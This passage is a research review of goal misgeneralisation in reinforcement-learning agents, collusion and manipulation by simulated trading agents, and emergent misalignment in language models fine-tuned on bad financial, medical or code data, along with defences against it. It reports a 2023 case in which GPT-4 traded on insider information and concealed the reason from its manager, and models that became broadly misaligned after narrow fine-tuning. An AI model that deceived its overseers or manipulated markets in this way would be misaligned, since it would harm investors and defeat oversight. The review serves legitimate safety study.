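The agent kept its skill, since it could still get past the obstacles, and the reward was correctly given for reaching the coin. But throughout training, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" had earned the same reward, and the agent's behaviour after the change fitted "reach the end". A rule as simple as "keep moving forward" would produce the same behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent had any internal idea of a goal. Researchers in this field usually use "goal" to mean whatever an agent's behaviour reliably achieves.

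Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, distinguish this failure, goal misgeneralisation, which can happen even when developers state the goal perfectly, from goal misspecification, in which they state it badly. Goal misgeneralisation is hard to detect because the agent may behave as intended in training and safety tests and go wrong only in use.

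### Two goals that training can't separate

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a formal version of the problem. Let U be the goal that developers reward and Ũ some other goal. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The training environment is ambiguous between the two goals if, under every condition σ that occurs in training,

the policies that are best for U = the policies that are best for Ũ

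An agent misgeneralises if it does as well as possible on the intended goal, U, under all the training conditions but, under new conditions, does as well as possible on a different goal, Ũ, and very badly on U. An agent that simply stops working under the new conditions doesn't count.

The power company could have this problem with tariffs. Suppose it wants to lower the highest hourly demand of the day, and it trains an agent on years in which demand always peaked in the early evening. In those years, lowering the day's highest demand and lowering evening demand require the same tariffs. Later, many customers buy electric cars and charge them at midnight, which becomes the busiest hour. An agent that learned to lower evening demand keeps evening prices high and night prices low. It is still good at shifting electricity use, but it now moves more use into the new peak.

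Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method may produce an agent that misgeneralises if the environment is ambiguous in this way and the two goals lead to very different results elsewhere. An agent that is best for Ũ everywhere is also best for U in training, so a method that accepts any agent with the best training results can't exclude it. More data from the same conditions wouldn't help. But the proof shows only that the failure is possible, not how likely it is, and real training methods are more likely to produce some of these agents than others.

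Friedl and colleagues are mainly concerned with training a system to answer questions honestly. If people grade the answers, a system that gives the answer it believes can earn the same reward as one that gives the answer the grader will accept, as long as the grader is right. In one of their examples, an engineer who can't spot subtle errors grades a system that judges whether computer code is correct. They also prove that if the grader's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable agent will learn to reproduce the grader's judgements, including the mistakes.

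Hall raises a similar problem about financial rules and wants tests of whether a trading agent values compliance or only avoids getting caught. The two kinds of agent may behave identically as long as supervisors detect every breach.

### Making training look for the exceptions

Training may include a few situations where the intended and unintended goals call for different behaviour. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) ask how many of these are enough for an agent to learn the intended goal. In their main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. The mouse is meant to learn to reach the cheese, but it may learn to go to the corner instead.

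Reinforcement learning normally aims for the highest average reward. Suppose that reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1, and that the cheese is away from the corner in only 1% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner then falls short of the best possible average by at most 0.01, so training that stops once an agent is within 0.02 of the best can stop with this mouse. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of mazes after training, and going to the corner reduces the reward by more than 0.8 in each of those mazes, the average shortfall is more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

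In general, let α be the share of such mazes in training and β their share in use. Let C be the least reward an agent loses by pursuing the wrong goal in any such maze, and ε the shortfall in average reward allowed in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is no greater than ε, training for average reward can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly and falls short on the right one by more than βC.

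They propose minimising the largest regret instead. Regret, as in the work of Richens and Everitt, is the gap between the reward an agent gets and the most that any agent could get. For each version of the mouse, a program called an adversary selects the training mazes by searching for those where regret is greatest. A mouse that ignores the cheese has a large regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, and the rarity of those mazes no longer matters.

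If training brings the mouse's largest regret in any maze to within ε of the minimum, its expected reward is within ε of the best possible for any mixture of the mazes. The minimum is zero because an ideal mouse can see the whole maze and act perfectly. The trained mouse's regret is therefore at most ε in every maze, and so is any average of its regrets.

Choosing the mazes with the lowest reward wouldn't work as well. If walls block off the cheese, every mouse earns nothing, so an adversary that looked for low rewards would keep choosing mazes from which a mouse can't learn. Regret in such a maze is zero, because no mouse could do better.

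Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three small grid worlds. One was the maze with cheese in the corner. In another, the cheese normally lay on a dish, and the unintended goal was to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys and used them to open chests. Collecting every key made sense in the training mazes, which mostly had 3 keys and 10 chests, but wasted time in the test mazes, which had 10 keys and 3 chests.

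The share of exceptional mazes in training ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Agents trained for average reward on randomly drawn mazes pursued the wrong goal until exceptions made up about 10% of mazes in the corner and key games, but only about 1% in the dish game. Langosco and colleagues found that 2% was enough in CoinRun.

The regret-based methods usually needed fewer exceptions. In the corner game, all of them learned the right goal with 1% exceptions. The most advanced one, which also made small random changes to the mazes, did well in all three games at every share of exceptions above zero.

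That version calculated the best possible score for each maze exactly, which developers usually can't do. A practical method has to estimate it, for example from the highest score the agent has reached in that maze. In the key game, where chests were scarce in the exceptional mazes, the agent rarely reached a high score by chance, so the estimated regret was too low. With this estimate, the method that changed the mazes did worse than ordinary training.

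The adversary also can't choose situations that its simulator never produces. When training contained no exceptions, the methods worked only if the random changes could create some, for instance by moving the cheese. If the power company's simulated town had no electric cars, no training method would reveal the midnight peak.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the exceptional situations. This assumption is reasonable for an agent rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze, but much less so for a trading agent rewarded for profit.

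### What an agent pursues after a second round of training

The proof by Friedl and colleagues doesn't show which of several possible goals an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict this from the agent's training history. Their experiments are relevant to fine-tuning because a trading agent fine-tuned by the power company would have trained for one goal and then another.

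Brown and Young trained agents to find a particular kind of object, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. They first trained twelve agents on one object each, then made eight copies of every agent and trained each copy on a second object, giving 108 agents in all. Each round of training lasted 3 million steps.

Each test maze contained two objects, and Brown and Young recorded which one the agent reached first. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes per pair. Some objects had colours or shapes that the agent had never seen, and it had not been trained how to choose between two objects.

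The choices were still fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent. Among the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often about 90% of the time.

Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on red crosses went mainly for crosses, whereas one trained on red diamonds went mainly for red objects. Both agents had learned their training task, so a developer couldn't have seen this difference in their training scores.

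Goals from the first round of training often persisted after the second. If both objects shared a feature, such as a cross shape, the agent's tendency to pursue that feature grew stronger, and it learned less about the second object's new features. Reversing the order of training could therefore change what the agent pursued.

To predict these choices, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. It describes an agent by ten numbers, from which it calculates a value v for every object. It then simulates training by adjusting the numbers to raise the value of the rewarded object, with faster changes for features that the network learns easily. The probability that the agent reaches object A before object B is

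P(A) = e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B) + 1)

where the 1 stands for reaching neither object before time runs out.

With the published settings and, for simplicity, a starting value of zero, training on a red cross gives that cross a value of about 1.43. A blue cross then has a value of 0.90 and a red diamond 0.42. If a maze contains both the blue cross and the red diamond, the predicted probability is 49% for the blue cross, 31% for the red diamond and 20% for neither.

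The same calculation explains why old goals limit the learning of new ones. If the agent now trains on blue crosses, their value has to rise only from 0.90 to 1.43, because the shape already supplies most of it. The colour blue therefore gains a little over a third of the value it would have gained in an untrained agent.

Brown and Young added 190 agents that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze, and tested the method on training histories that they hadn't used to fit it. The error in the table is how much larger the method's penalty was, on average, than that of a forecaster who knew how often the agent reached each object.

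| Information used in the prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| All rounds of training, in order | 0.153 |
| All rounds of training, ignoring their order | 0.155 |
| The last round only | 0.207 |
| None (equal probabilities) | 0.368 |

Earlier training matters, since predictions based only on the last round were much worse. The order of training mattered little on average but a lot in some cases. Even scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices left an error of 0.092, so the method closed more than three-quarters of the gap between the error from guessing and that error.

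In 79% to 88% of pairs, it also picked the object that the agent reached more often. The percentage depends on whether the calculation included the mazes in which the agent reached neither object. Brown and Young calculated these percentages on the same agents they had used to fit the method. Reusing the agents probably makes little difference, because the average error was almost the same for new training histories as for familiar ones.

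A harder test was to fit the method only to agents with one round of training and then predict the choices of agents with two. The error rose to 0.185, still about half that of guessing. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to predict the effect of fine-tuning in advance.

Brown and Young tested only one kind of network and one training algorithm, and they trained only one agent for each history. The influence of shape probably reflects the type of image-processing network they used. They were motivated partly by emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example behaves badly more broadly, but their agents could only move around mazes. A trading agent's inputs contain no crosses or colours, and no one has published a similar list of the features that most influence what such an agent pursues.

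### Val and Flo

Hall applies the idea of skilled agents with unwelcome aims to financial markets, using two imaginary trading agents. Both are possible future systems.

"Val" estimates an asset's fair value, the price that reflects all available information. It buys when the market price is below that value and sells when the price is above it. Its developers might train it on all past price changes and all readable, relevant financial data. Its trades would push prices towards fair value, which is useful to everyone else.

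Hall's main worries about Val are failures of skill. A tiny change in prices might switch its signal from "buy" to "strong sell", much as invisible changes to a photograph of a panda once led an image classifier to label it a gibbon. In a long calm period, investors might also move so much money to systems like Val that a shock would hit them all at once. He also worries about Val's goal. If managers fine-tune it with human ratings, because they can't specify exactly what they want, nobody will know precisely what reward it has learned to pursue.

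"Flo" studies what the other traders must do and how they respond to price changes. A sudden change in supply and demand would hurt Val's performance, but Flo could profit from it. Hall fears that Flo might learn to make such changes larger or more frequent. This tendency could stay hidden until such a change occurred.

Part of Flo's method already exists. Hall points out that some high-frequency programs send small orders and observe how others respond. He also cites research in which agents that learn together influence one another's training, so Flo's aims might change as other traders' programs change.

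Flo isn't a clear case of goal misgeneralisation. If its developers reward profit and it profits by amplifying a shock, it has done what they rewarded. Under the distinction Bengio and colleagues draw, the problem is then a badly specified goal. But the developers may have intended a narrower goal, such as profiting from good forecasts, and past data may not distinguish that goal from the one Flo learned.

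### Forecasting traders and moving them

Suppose several funds automatically buy a share whenever its price reaches $100.10, and their buying lifts the price to $100.40. A trading firm's records contain 20 days on which the price climbed to $100.09. On all 20 days, good news about the company pushed the price up to $100.10, and the funds bought.

The firm trains two agents on these records. The forecaster buys 1,000 shares at $100.09 if good news makes the funds likely to buy. The mover buys 1,000 shares whenever the price is close enough to $100.10 for its own order to trigger the funds' buying. Both sell at $100.40. On the 20 recorded days they place identical orders, and each makes 1,000 × $0.31 = $310 a day, or $6,200 in total.

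Then comes a day when the price drifts up to $100.09 with no news.

| Situation | Forecaster | Mover |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded day with good news | Buys and earns $310 | Buys and earns $310 |
| Live day without news | Doesn't trade | Buys, lifts the price to $100.10, and sells to the funds for a profit of about $300 |

Once the funds finish buying on the live day, the price falls back because nothing supports the higher level. The funds lose money, and anyone who took the price as information about the company was misled. The example assumes that 1,000 shares are enough to move the price by one cent and that the funds follow their rule exactly.

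Adding days without news to the historical test wouldn't solve this, because recorded prices don't react to orders. The mover would only lose its trading costs, so trying to move the funds would look unprofitable in the test. The agent would then learn in live trading that it is profitable.

If the reward is profit, training for minimax regret could make things worse by teaching the forecaster to act like the mover. On the day without news, the forecaster earns about $300 less than it could have, so the adversary would select such days for training. The reward would have to include a penalty for setting off other traders, and someone would have to work out how to measure that. Hall notes that human traders already have the same incentive, which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority deals with through rules against market abuse.

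A more useful test would be to put each agent in a simulated market with funds that react to prices, remove the news, and observe whether the agent buys. This would work only if the simulated funds followed rules similar to those of real funds.

### Traders that learn to hold back

Agents can also learn to influence one another. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market where several reinforcement-learning traders have private information about an asset. The simulation also includes passive participants and a market maker who sets prices, according to The Decoder's *AI trading bots can independently learn to coordinate for higher profits*. The traders don't communicate, and nobody programmed them to coordinate.

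An informed trader has a reason to keep orders small. The market maker takes a large purchase as a sign that the asset is worth more than its price and raises the price, which reduces the trader's profit per share. If all the informed traders hold back, they all earn more, but each could earn even more by trading heavily while the others hold back.

According to Hall's summary of the 2024 version of the study, the traders' profits were almost as high as those of a full cartel in some conditions. When the market had little random noise, the traders learned price-trigger strategies, in which a trader holds back until an unusual price movement suggests that another trader has stopped holding back.

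An invented example shows why this works. Two traders earn $10,000 each a day if both hold back and $6,000 each if both trade heavily. If only one trades heavily, it earns $14,000. But its order moves the price, and the other trader responds by trading heavily for the next five days. Compared with holding back throughout, the first trader gains $4,000 on the first day and then loses 5 × $4,000 = $20,000 over the next five. An agent that has experienced this often enough will learn to keep its orders small.

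In a noisy market, a price movement is weak evidence of what the other traders did, so strategies triggered by price movements are unreliable. The simulated traders still earned unusually high profits because they all learned to be too cautious. They probably stopped placing large orders after some lost money through bad luck.

Hall reports that prices contained less information about the asset's value and that it became harder to trade without moving the price. This happened without any agent developing a new goal, as each was still maximising its own profit. Testing one agent alone would not have revealed the problem, which arises only when several learn together.

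A similar pattern might appear if several power suppliers bought the same kind of learning agent to set their tariffs. Hardt and colleagues showed that competition can remove a firm's power to steer people, and that firms can regain it by colluding. The comparison with power suppliers is only an analogy, because the simulation by Dou and colleagues contains no retail customers.

### Investors that learn to sell

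Learning agents can also coordinate on something that harms them all. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, an article the European Central Bank published in May 2026, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues describe simulations from their working paper *Ex Machina*. The views are their own, not the bank's.

In the simulations, AI investors hold shares in a mutual fund and decide whether to redeem them for cash. The right decision depends on economic fundamentals, the conditions that determine how likely the fund is to default. If fundamentals are weak enough, the fund is insolvent whatever the investors do. If they are strong enough, the fund can survive even if everyone redeems. In between, it makes sense for each investor to do what the others do.

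Anand and colleagues compared investors that used Q-learning with investors that were large language models. Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning that estimates what each action earns and updates the estimate after every result. The language models received a description of the situation and reasoned about it.

All the Q-learning investors redeemed, even when fundamentals were strong. The cause is known as the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either. Suppose redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 2 nine times out of ten and nothing if the fund defaults. Staying is worth 1.8 on average. An investor starts with that estimate and, after each result, moves it halfway towards what it received. One default reduces the estimate to 0.9, which is less than 1, so the investor redeems from then on and never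 gets the good results that would correct the estimate, unless its program makes it try staying again.

The language models never redeemed when fundamentals were strong. They were less predictable when fundamentals were in the middle range, because identical models with identical instructions reached different conclusions about what the others would do. When each model also received its own slightly inaccurate information about fundamentals, their beliefs became more alike and they tended to act together. This kind of information had no effect on the Q-learning investors.

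Anand and colleagues contrast the Q-learning result with the collusion that Dou and colleagues found. The colluding traders all gained from coordinating, whereas the investors got themselves stuck in an outcome that was bad for all of them. In both simulations, the agents learned by trial and error to increase their own earnings. Knowing what developers reward an agent for is therefore not enough to predict what a group of such agents will do.

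The two kinds of investor had the same goal and faced the same decision, but behaved very differently because they learned in different ways. A company that buys a "trading AI" to repurpose it would therefore need to know how it learned, as well as what its developers wanted it to do.

### From small worlds to real markets and power networks

A small simulated world is useful for showing that a failure is possible and finding its cause. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could move the cheese while keeping everything else the same, and they knew the right answer in every maze. Researchers can't run the same kind of controlled test on a real stock exchange, because they can't repeat a day of trading with the news removed.

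The numbers from these games are much less likely to apply elsewhere. Ordinary training needed about 1% of the mazes to be exceptions in one game and 10% in two others, although the games were very similar. There is no basis for applying either figure to a market, where it isn't clear how to count the exceptions.

The simulations of collusion and redemption also depend on many agents that learn by trial and error in a stable environment. It is uncertain how common such agents are. Anand and colleagues say reinforcement learning is commonly used in algorithmic trading. But in the Dutch survey that Hall cites, proprietary traders relied mostly on simpler methods, and most saw reinforcement learning as promising for the future. The two statements cover different firms and dates, so both may be accurate.

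Real traders are also more varied than simulated ones. Hall thinks AI traders with different data and time horizons could be as diverse as today's human traders, although he expects them to become more alike over the medium term. If they do, the simulations would become a better guide to real markets.

Anand and colleagues suggest that their findings extend to bank runs, currency attacks and runs on stablecoins (digital tokens designed to keep a steady value). In these cases, as in the fund, each investor's best choice depends on fundamentals and on what the others do. Some parts of a power network may also have this feature. For example, if thousands of home batteries ran on the same learning program, they might all charge at the cheapest hour and create a new peak. By contrast, a household's best time to cook dinner hardly depends on what its neighbours do.

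None of these experiments moved an agent from one domain to another. The mice were trained and tested in mazes, and the simulated traders stayed in their markets. An order-flow agent might fail to make sense of meter readings, and it would then have no skill to apply to the wrong goal. Goal misgeneralisation is therefore a greater danger if transfer works well, and the power company would need to test skill and goals separately. After confirming that an agent can lower demand in a simulated town, the company's engineers could move the peak to midnight and check whether the agent adjusts its prices to match.

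## Experiments on language models trained on narrow financial tasks

The agents in those mazes and markets could only move or trade, but a language model can answer questions on almost any subject. Researchers can therefore fine-tune one on a single narrow task and check whether its behaviour has changed on unrelated ones. Several groups have done this with financial advice, and their results are the most direct evidence that narrow training in finance can change behaviour elsewhere.

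These experiments produced emergent misalignment, which partly motivated Brown and Young's maze experiments. Unlike in goal misgeneralisation, the training examples are bad, but the harmful effects extend surprisingly far beyond them.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 with GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. They fine-tuned it on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer whose code had security flaws that the answer didn't mention. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that some answers told users to electrocute themselves and others argued for wiping out humanity.

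A second language model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish, which the grader might otherwise score as misaligned. Most later studies use the same thresholds.

GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on one set of eight questions and 6% of the time on another set of 48. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions afterwards because they had produced interesting behaviour. Betley and colleagues had fixed the 48 in advance, so 6% is the fairer estimate.

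The control experiment kept the vulnerable code but changed the requests so that users asked for it as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the broad misalignment then largely disappeared. Because the code was nearly identical, the flaws alone can't explain the effect. The apparent intention behind them had changed from hiding flaws from the user to supplying them on request.

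### Six thousand pieces of risky advice

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on advice instead of code, using three datasets written by language models: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up extreme sports. The financial dataset has 6,000 rows, each pairing a question about money with a plausible but unsafe reply. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a dataset of the same kind and size, which includes advice to put emergency savings into volatile assets and to borrow money for speculation.

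*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports in its summary of the work that the effect appeared in three model families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Even a single adapter (a small set of added weights) in its simplest form could produce it.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%. In *em-risky_financial-narrow*, a model description on the sharing site Hugging Face, cds-jb reports a rise in misaligned answers from 0.0% to 33.5% for Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion parameters to Llama's 70 billion. The two rates come from separate tests, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of model size.

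OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including personal finance, law and car maintenance. They used GPT-4o to write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to each question, then fine-tuned separate copies of the model on them. The correct answers didn't cause misalignment, but the wrong answers caused it to a similar degree in every subject. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones. After training on bad car maintenance advice, for example, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

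Good financial advice is therefore a useful control, because it shows that the misalignment in GPT-4o came from training on bad financial advice rather than from specialising in finance. Wang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on ordinary human-written data produced broad misalignment only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was slightly misaligned. Most of the dramatic results come from data that researchers deliberately made bad.

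### A persona that was there before

Fine-tuning a language model on bad advice about savings can affect its answers about ruling the world. One explanation is that the model represents what kind of person is writing, and that this representation influences its answers on every subject. Fine-tuning on reckless financial advice would then shift the model towards writing like a reckless person in general. Order-flow models similarly infer the mix of traders from a sequence of orders.

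Such evidence can build up quickly, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the writer is reckless, and a reckless writer is 50 times as likely as a careful one to give a particular piece of bad advice. After three such pieces of advice, the odds are 50³/1,000, or 125 to 1, that the writer is reckless. If the user had asked for bad examples to use in a course, careful and reckless writers would be about equally likely to supply them, and the odds would hardly change. That fits the educational control, although fine-tuning adjusts weights and doesn't necessarily carry out this calculation.

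Nadaf tested the explanation on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He fed the model the same answer twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the words were identical, any difference in the model's internal activity as it processed them came from the description. Repeating this for many answers gave four main directions of difference for each subject, within an internal state of 5,120 numbers. The directions for four unrelated subjects overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would, and most of the shared part lay outside the directions associated with writing style.

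Nadaf extracted these directions before any training on bad data, and then tried removing them and adding them. If h is the model's internal state and U holds the directions to remove, the two operations are

removal: h′ = h − U Uᵀh

addition: h′ = h + c × v

where v is the persona signal and c is the dose. Removal deletes only the part of the state that lies along the chosen directions. With a state of (3, 4) and a direction of (1, 0), for instance, it leaves (0, 4).

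| What Nadaf did | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on harmful data, no intervention | 27.7% |
| Removed the persona directions throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Removed random directions instead | 27.5% |
| Added the persona signal to the untouched model, highest usable dose | 45.4% |

Smaller doses of the added signal produced rates of 0.3%, 5.6% and 19.8%, and a random signal of the same strength had no effect. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because intervening on one structure both prevented and produced the behaviour.

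As a side effect, the removal stopped the fine-tuned model from giving the bad advice it had been trained to give, and its score for doing so fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf can't tell whether he removed something specific to misalignment or the model's general ability to play a bad character. Timing also mattered, because removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. He extracted the directions from a model that had already been trained as an assistant, so they may come from that stage rather than from the original training on text.

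Wang and colleagues found something similar in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, of which a few are active at a time. One feature, which corresponded to a toxic persona, was especially active in the misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. In a related experiment, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini received rewards for insecure code, and its written reasoning then sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona.

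Financial training affected medical answers in Nadaf's model too, raising the log-probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones by 51 nats. Medical training raised the equivalent measure for finance by only 11 nats. This comparison covers one pair of subjects in one model, so it can't establish that the effects of financial training generally spread further than those of medical training.

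### Keeping the change inside finance

Developers can limit the spread during fine-tuning. One method adds a penalty when the new model's probabilities move away from those of the original:

total loss = ordinary prediction penalty + λ × D(new model, original model)

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. Suppose the original model gives a harmless answer a probability of 0.99 and a harmful one 0.01, and fine-tuning changes these to 0.70 and 0.30. The divergence is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.99) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.01), or about 0.78. With λ at 0.1, this adds 0.078 to the loss.

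Another method mixes ordinary, harmless chat into the training data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, from one training run each. Before this training, the model's rate was 0.1%.

| Bad training data | No protection | KL penalty | 5% random chat | 5% selected chat |
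|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

For the last column, Kaczér and colleagues chose chat examples to which an aligned model assigned a much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models did. They also left out refusals, which had made the fine-tuned models less coherent. Random chat examples sometimes reduced coherence too. With the security data, they raised the share of incoherent answers from 19% to 26%.

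The KL penalty prevented the model from learning some new tasks. In one test, which used algebra with the meanings of the usual symbols swapped, the model scored 30% to 38% after ordinary fine-tuning but no more than 1% with the penalty. Yet the penalty slightly improved results on questions in Faroese, another unfamiliar task. A power company that used the penalty when fine-tuning a language model to set tariffs would have to test whether the model could still learn how households respond.

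Kaczér and colleagues didn't test financial data, but cds-jb did, and applied the penalty differently. Kaczér and colleagues measured the divergence on the harmful training examples, so the penalty also made the narrow behaviour harder to learn. cds-jb applied the penalty to a separate set of harmless answers to general questions, which left the model free to change within finance. There, 23.8% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 2.2% for the original model. One of the misaligned answers recommended insider trading as the fastest way to make money. On general questions, 0.0% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 33.5% for the model trained without the penalty.

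A model can therefore learn to give bad financial advice without becoming broadly misaligned, but keeping the two separate requires a suitable set of general answers. The set that came with the original data didn't cover the questions to which the misalignment was spreading, so cds-jb had to add 1,500 answers about values and identity. A developer can do this only for kinds of questions where someone has already found misalignment.

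Stopping training earlier can help prevent misalignment too. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on insecure code, the models usually learned the task before they became broadly misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the coding skill by step 8 of 40, with no detectable misalignment. In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, stopping early enough avoided it and kept at least 90% of the skill.

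Repairing a model after training can also take little data. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But Domingues and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that a repaired model can pass the standard questions and still misbehave when particular words in a prompt trigger the old pattern. A low rate of misaligned answers to general questions may therefore mean only that the behaviour is hidden.

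### From advice to advice, and from code to conversation

A sceptic could reply that the financial experiments involve very little transfer. Researchers train the model to answer people's questions badly, then test it by asking more questions. One of the eight standard test questions asks for a quick way to make money, which is related to finance. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment was harder to separate from the trained task when the training subject was close in meaning to the test. On this view, the model has learned to give harmful advice, and the change of subject is superficial.

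Domingues and colleagues dealt with the problem of related questions by removing test items on the same subject as the training data. They then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, before and after fine-tuning. Their measure is the increase divided by the largest increase possible:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 50% of its answers before training and 60% after, Δ is 0.10/0.50, or 0.2. Across eight models, training on wrong financial advice produced an average rate of 18% on the standard eight questions, higher than training on a dataset that taught models to flatter users. But the average Δ over the eight behaviours was less than half as large for the financial dataset as for the flattery dataset. The standard questions may therefore exaggerate how far financial training spreads compared with other kinds.

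The experiment with insecure code is the best answer to the sceptic. A model trained to write flawed programs also gave harmful answers in ordinary conversation, which differs from coding in both task and subject. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes another dataset, made up of number sequences. These look more like market data than advice does, but a language model wrote them after being told to act as a malicious agent.

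The longer jump, from insecure code to misaligned answers, is also less reliable, which weakens this reply. In Domingues and colleagues' tests, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the standard eight questions, although discrimination did increase. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the original result in GPT-4o, but found consistent misalignment from insecure code in only 2 of 12 models with publicly available weights. In Nadaf's model, the answers didn't show the original contrast between training on insecure code and training on the same code with an educational purpose. Versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained with the educational purpose did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

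Researchers also disagree about whether the effect is stronger in larger models. Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on code had consistent effects only in models above 200 billion parameters. The correlation between model size and the strength of the effect was 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical data. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and effect across their thirteen datasets. The largest change was in Ministral-3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, and the smallest were in the two newest models. Kaczér and colleagues cite work that produced the effect in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters.

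Some of this conflict comes from differences in measurement. Schreiber and Goldstein asked models to complete sentences and counted an effect only if the difference from a model trained on secure code was statistically significant in both of two runs. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination of model and dataset once. Ministral's general ability also fell by 6.7 percentage points, so part of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B changed the least, but this may not be because it is newer, since its adapter could modify only some of the parts that other models' adapters modified.

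*An Emergent Mirage* questions how robust the effect is with financial data in particular, by training one model alternately on bad and good advice. Nadaf replies that the good and bad answers in that experiment differed in length. He argues that matching the lengths removed an apparent immunity to retraining but not the misalignment. The initial effect of bad financial advice has held up better than the effect of insecure code. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), four models with different earlier training all became misaligned after training on each of the three advice datasets, including the financial one.

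### The insider trader of 2023

In an older and better-known demonstration from 2023, Scheurer and colleagues also put a language model in a financial role, but didn't train it for that role. They told GPT-4 to act as an automated investment manager at an invented firm. It received a tip about an unannounced merger, traded on it, and then concealed the reason in its report to a fictional manager, although no one had instructed it to lie.

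Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the behaviour doesn't show that GPT-4 had a deceptive aim of its own, because the prompt supplied the role and the objective. He tested two newer models in a similar scenario. One model's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when the manager didn't already know about it, and the other's was 13 points higher. The chance to mislead somebody therefore affected the answer, although the size of the effect depended heavily on the wording of the question.

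Adding an explicit strategy, which was to describe the trade as the result of public analysis, raised the preference for concealment by 48 and 24 points over giving the model only a goal and a motive. The demonstration is useful evidence of how a general model may act in a financial role, but not of the effects of narrow training, because GPT-4's weights never changed.

### General models before they learned finance

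Every model in these experiments could already discuss medicine, crime and politics before training on bad financial advice. Like Centaur, they combined a small amount of specialised training with abilities learned from an enormous amount of text. Nadaf produced misalignment by adding a signal to a model that had never trained on the bad data, so the financial examples needed only to bring out something the model could already do.

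An order-flow model such as TradeFM has no comparable range of abilities, and it has learned no characters from novels or online arguments. Its closest equivalent to a persona might be a representation of the mix of traders. If so, training it on the orders of market manipulators might make it generate manipulative orders in shares it had never seen. That transfer would be worrying, but the model would still only be producing orders.

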